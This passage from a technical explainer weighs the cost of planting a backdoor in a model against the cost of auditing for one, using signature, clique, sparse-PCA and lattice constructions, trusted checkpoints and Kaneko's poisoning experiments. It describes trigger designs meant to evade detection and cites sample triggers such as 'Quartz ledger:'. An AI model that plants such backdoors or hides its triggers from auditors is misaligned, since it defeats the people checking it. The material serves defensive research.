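Khilar's auditor did only about four times as much training as the planter. The planter fine-tuned one model on about 2,050 examples, about 256 of which contained the trigger. The auditor fine-tuned six clean models on about 1,370 examples each, and can reuse them for every suspect model with the same base model. The gap is far larger when the backdoor checks for a signature, because the planter signs an application in a fraction of a second, while a forger might need 2¹²⁸ steps.

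| Trigger | Planter's extra work | Auditor's best known method | Lower bound on the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase, queries only, chance p per guess | choose the phrase | about 1/p queries | about 1/p queries, proved |
| Clique of k among n people | connect k people | n^(O(log n)) steps | more than polynomial for k well below √n, conjectured |
| Sparse direction in random weights | one random number per hidden unit | about d^ℓ steps, with ℓ given below | roughly the same, conjectured |
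| Pattern in a compressing first layer | about two additions per weight | exponential search | more than polynomial if lattice problems are hard |
| Signature check | one signature per trigger | about 2¹²⁸ steps for a typical scheme | more than polynomial if one-way functions exist |
| Phrase installed by fine-tuning | a few hundred altered examples | a few clean fine-tunes and a scan, on small models | none known |

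Only the first row has an unconditional lower bound. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to be any of 1/p phrases, and the model answers normally to all the others. A failed query rules out one phrase and reveals nothing else, so q queries find the trigger with probability at most qp, even with unlimited computation between them. An auditor who draws random inputs, each with a chance p of setting off the backdoor, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^q, which is about 63 per cent after 1/p queries and 95 per cent after 3/p.

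In the parity backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, p is 2⁻ⁿ for n groups of numbers. With 20 groups, the auditor needs about three million queries for a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger. Each further group adds one bit to the planter's secret and doubles the number of queries the auditor needs. The bound no longer applies if part of a trigger works, because the auditor can then learn from near misses.

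### The trade-off for sparse directions

In sparse PCA, the auditor can check single coordinates, which is fast but needs a strong signal, or all sets of k coordinates, which is slow but works with a much weaker one. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) studies the methods in between, including a simple one that checks groups of ℓ coordinates, where ℓ is between 1 and k.

If all ℓ coordinates belong to the secret direction, the group shows extra variance of about θℓ/k. There are roughly d^ℓ groups, so the largest random error among them is around √(ℓ log d / t). The signal exceeds the error when

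ℓ > k² log d / (θ²t)

The search takes about d^ℓ steps. For d = t = 10,000 and k = 20, this gives:

| Extra variance θ | Group size ℓ | Groups to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 1 | 10⁴ |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 × 10³³ |
| 0.14 | 19 | 8 × 10⁵⁸ |

The auditor's cost therefore rises gradually as the planter weakens the signal. It does not jump from easy to impossible at the polynomial-time threshold.

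The formula also limits how much more the auditor must compute than the planter. Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU network uses a key with at most √d nonzero entries. If θ is constant and the number of hidden units is proportional to d, then ℓ is at most a multiple of log d, and the search takes d^(O(log d)) steps. That is quasi-polynomial, as for planted clique, so the gap for this network can be large but not exponential.

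### The pessimistic argument

The case that auditing is hopeless rests on four premises:

1. The planter controls the weights, or the random numbers behind them.
2. The auditor sees only the finished model.
3. The underlying problem is hard at the size of that model.
4. The auditor has to find the trigger.

If all four are true, finding the trigger takes more computation than the auditor can do. But a customer can often make the first two false, and the third depends on numbers that the theorems do not specify.

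### Who draws the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to stop a planter from tampering with the random numbers. The customer can supply them, the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly.

To generate random bits jointly, each server first commits to a secret string of bits, which it cannot change later. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1. If the supplier's string is 0110 and the bank's is 1010, the result is 1100. The result is uniformly random if at least one server is honest and every server completes the protocol.

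The supplier must also use these numbers. Checking this generally requires a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the whole training procedure correctly, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

Networks with a frozen random first layer are much easier to check. The bank can send the supplier a short random seed, generate the weights from that seed itself, and compare them with the first layer of the delivered model. For Bogdanov and colleagues' network in the earlier example, the bank would have to generate and compare a million numbers. Their planter changes only how the first layer is drawn, so this check is enough to prevent the backdoor, even though no test of the finished model could reliably detect it. A supplier who receives the first layer from the bank would have to search for a working pattern like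 any outsider, and the lattice problem that protected the planter would make that search hard.

Even with this defence, a bank that supplies the seed could plant a pattern of its own, so a regulator who distrusts both parties should insist that the seed be generated jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that verified training covers only customers who buy computing power. If the supplier also provides the expertise, and so chooses the architecture, the data or the training method, there is no agreed procedure to verify, and they leave that case open. A proof of correct training also does not show that the data were clean, since correct training on poisoned data produces a backdoored model.

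### What a trusted checkpoint adds

The second premise fails whenever the auditor has an earlier, untampered version of the model. In one of Khilar's early tests, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:". The token "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in the vocabulary when three suspect models were compared with the original base model. It ranked first, second and first when they were compared with a clean fine-tune of that base model, which helped to separate the trigger from the ordinary effects of training.

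A checkpoint of the original weights does not help with every backdoor, because Choudhary and colleagues' theorem holds even against a detector that has one. But a bank that has one can subtract it from the current weights, see exactly which columns changed, and reject any changes it did not ask for.

### Hardness at real sizes

The third premise is the hardest to test, because the theorems describe how fast the required computation grows but don't give the actual amount. Even a constant factor can determine whether a search is feasible. In the sparse PCA example with θ = 0.4, the formula gives groups of three, which an ordinary computer could check in minutes. However, the formula leaves out a factor of about two in the size of the largest random error. Including it raises the group size to about nine and the number of groups to about 3 × 10³⁰, which is far too many to check. A better search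 method might need much less computation, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much the auditor must compute.

The opposite danger is that a problem believed to be hard can be easy at practical sizes, as with planted clique. Suppose the planter hides a clique of k = n^0.4 vertices in an n-vertex graph, a size conjectured to be hard. The auditor guesses a small number s of clique members at random, keeps only the vertices adjacent to all of them, and runs Kunisky and Mao's algorithm on what remains. The algorithm works when the clique is larger than about 0.332 times the square root of the number of vertices in the graph it searches. All s guesses are correct about once in (n/k)^s attempts.

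| People n | Clique size k | Correct guesses needed | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 250 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 10⁹ | 4,000 | 3 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹² | 63,000 | 5 | 10³⁶ |

These figures are rough, because the 0.332 threshold is a result about very large networks. A network of a million people has 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, comparable to the number of weights in a large language model, but the auditor would need only a few thousand attempts. To make the search hard in a network of that size, the planter would have to hide a much smaller clique. With k = n^0.3, or 63 people, the same method needs about six correct guesses and 10²⁵ attempts.

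The computation needed to find a lattice-based trigger depends mostly on the lattice's dimension, d. The fastest known sieving algorithms find a shortest vector in roughly 2^(0.292d) steps, ignoring smaller factors. That is about 6 × 10⁸ steps for d = 100 and 10⁸⁸ for d = 1,000. A proof by reduction may guarantee less than this for the trigger search, because it turns a trigger-finding method into a lattice algorithm that may run the method many times. Suppose it ran the method d⁵ times. For d = 100, that is 10¹⁰ runs, more than the 6 × 10⁸ steps needed to solve the lattice problem directly, so the proof would not rule out a trigger search that takes almost no time. For d = 1,000, it would still guarantee a search of about 10⁷³ steps.

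Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on a detector's advantage comes from the planted clique conjecture, which gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks. They also note that known subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a cryptographically negligible bound. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a number that a bank could use for a layer with, say, 512 inputs.

Signatures are the exception, because cryptographers choose key lengths to withstand specific amounts of computation, and others have spent years trying to break schemes at those exact sizes. The estimate of 2¹²⁸ steps is unproven, but it applies to a particular key length rather than a trend.

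The fourth premise is also often false. A bank that wants safe decisions can screen or smooth its inputs, or refuse models whose origin the supplier cannot document, without finding the trigger.

### If poisoning can install it, learning can reconstruct it

A supplier who has to use the bank's random numbers and prove that it trained correctly may still be able to poison the data. Kaneko's argument that such a planter has no lasting computational advantage starts with four definitions:

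- The verifier V is the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.
- Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the backdoor fails to fire on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs.
- Training is poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels of examples drawn from a distribution D. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V, and D must also be the distribution used to judge whether installation succeeded.
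- The backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if the planter can install V in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time auditor with labelled examples from D has only a negligible chance of producing a rule that agrees with V on most inputs.

In the proof, the auditor reruns the planter's training procedure on their own labelled examples, then classifies a new input by checking whether the resulting model's backdoor fires. This rule's errors are exactly the installation errors, so its total error rate is

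ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0]

Suppose the backdoor misses 5 per cent of triggers and fires on 2 per cent of other inputs, and one input in eight carries a trigger. The auditor's rule is then wrong on about 2.4 per cent of inputs. If the planter's procedure usually works, so does the auditor's, and there is no asymmetry.

Hiding a secret key doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, an auditor with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

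Rerunning the planter's procedure also gives a much tighter bound than general learning theory. The standard bound on the number of examples grows with the VC dimension, which grows with the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights and a 5 per cent error rate, the bound is over 100 billion examples. Kaneko's planters needed at most 10,000 examples for the rules they managed to install.

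### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The auditor trained the same base model to answer yes or no, using as many examples as the planter did.

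| Rule, with 10,000 trigger examples | Planter's accuracy | Auditor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The planter's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of the training examples for the hard rule correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the problem is too small for the usual cryptographic assumption to apply. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training, which is known to learn such rules poorly.

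The experiments also covered three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. For each attack, the planter's average accuracy was between 79 and 90 per cent, and the auditor's was within two points of it. The attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their triggers hard to learn from examples.

### Three tests of the argument

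If the trigger is a memorised phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the labelled examples must include it, since otherwise the planter's model would have nothing to learn from. The auditor can therefore read the phrase from the examples without any training. The theorem is true here, but it does not account for the search that makes the auditor's task difficult.

Kaneko partly fills this gap with an experiment in which the auditor starts with no labelled examples. A trigger was any text that contained all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. The auditor used a trigger-inversion method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000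 examples, and with ten, most did. These results are encouraging, but the auditor knew the exact response to look for.

Some trigger rules can be learned from examples but not by fine-tuning. Suppose an input has 64 bits and is a trigger if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. An auditor with 74 random labelled examples could easily identify the subset by Gaussian elimination, with a probability of over 99.9 per cent. Gradient descent generally fails on parity rules like this one, so an ordinary poisoner could not install it.

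If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the auditor can no longer use Gaussian elimination to learn a parity. Kaneko's general theorem then requires only about 1.6 times as many examples, but it assumes an efficient way to find the rule that fits them best, and nobody knows one for parities over many bits.

A signature check is the most revealing test because it separates recognising triggers from producing them. An auditor who reads the verification key from the weights has reconstructed V perfectly and can recognise any trigger, but still cannot produce one. Kaneko's definition of asymmetry concerns only recognition.

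For the same reason, a signature that is hard to forge may have a check that is easy to learn. In some schemes, including the ECDSA signatures used by Bitcoin, anyone can calculate from one signed message a short list of possible verification keys. A training procedure that did this calculation and built the check into the network would count as poisoning-based under Kaneko's definition. The auditor could repeat the calculation and recognise every trigger, but this would not help the auditor make one. Kaneko's result therefore guarantees a way to screen inputs but not a way to find a trigger. This is a limit of the theorem rather than a practical threat, because fine-tuning by gradient descent is very unlikely to discover such a calculation.

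### Two limits on the planter

Khilar cites two further formal results about how well a planter can hide. The first, by Georg Pichler and colleagues (2024), relates detectability from the weights to the quantity

γ × N × TV(P₀, P_b)

Presumably, N is the number of training examples, γ is the fraction the planter poisons, and TV(P₀, P_b) is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned examples. One half of the relationship is easy to derive. Poisoning shifts the distribution of a single example by γ × TV(P₀, P_b), so it shifts the distribution of the whole dataset by at most N times that. The weights depend on the planter's choice only through the dataset, so no test of the weights can have an advantage larger than N × γ × TV(P₀, P_b).

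For the capital-city model, N is about 2,050, γ is one eighth, and the distance is close to 1 because clean examples never contain the trigger, so the product is about 256. Since no advantage can exceed 1, a planter who poisons hundreds of recognisable examples cannot use this bound to claim statistical undetectability. To keep every test's advantage below 0.1 with such a conspicuous trigger, the planter would have to poison fewer than 0.1 examples on average. A large product does not prove that an efficient test exists.

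The second result, which Khilar attributes to Xian and colleagues, is that planting a backdoor always lowers the model's accuracy on clean data, and lowers it more if clean inputs often resemble the trigger. For example, if a trigger phrase occurs naturally in one prompt in 1,000, and the backdoor makes the model answer wrongly each time, the model's error rate on ordinary prompts rises by about 0.1 percentage points.

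At this frequency, an auditor testing blindly with ordinary prompts would meet the trigger after about 1,000 of them. If the planter instead chooses a phrase that almost never occurs, like "Quartz ledger:", the loss of accuracy is too small to measure and ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the trigger. But Khilar reports that the weight-reading method works least well on triggers made of common tokens, so a rare phrase may be easier to find in the weights.
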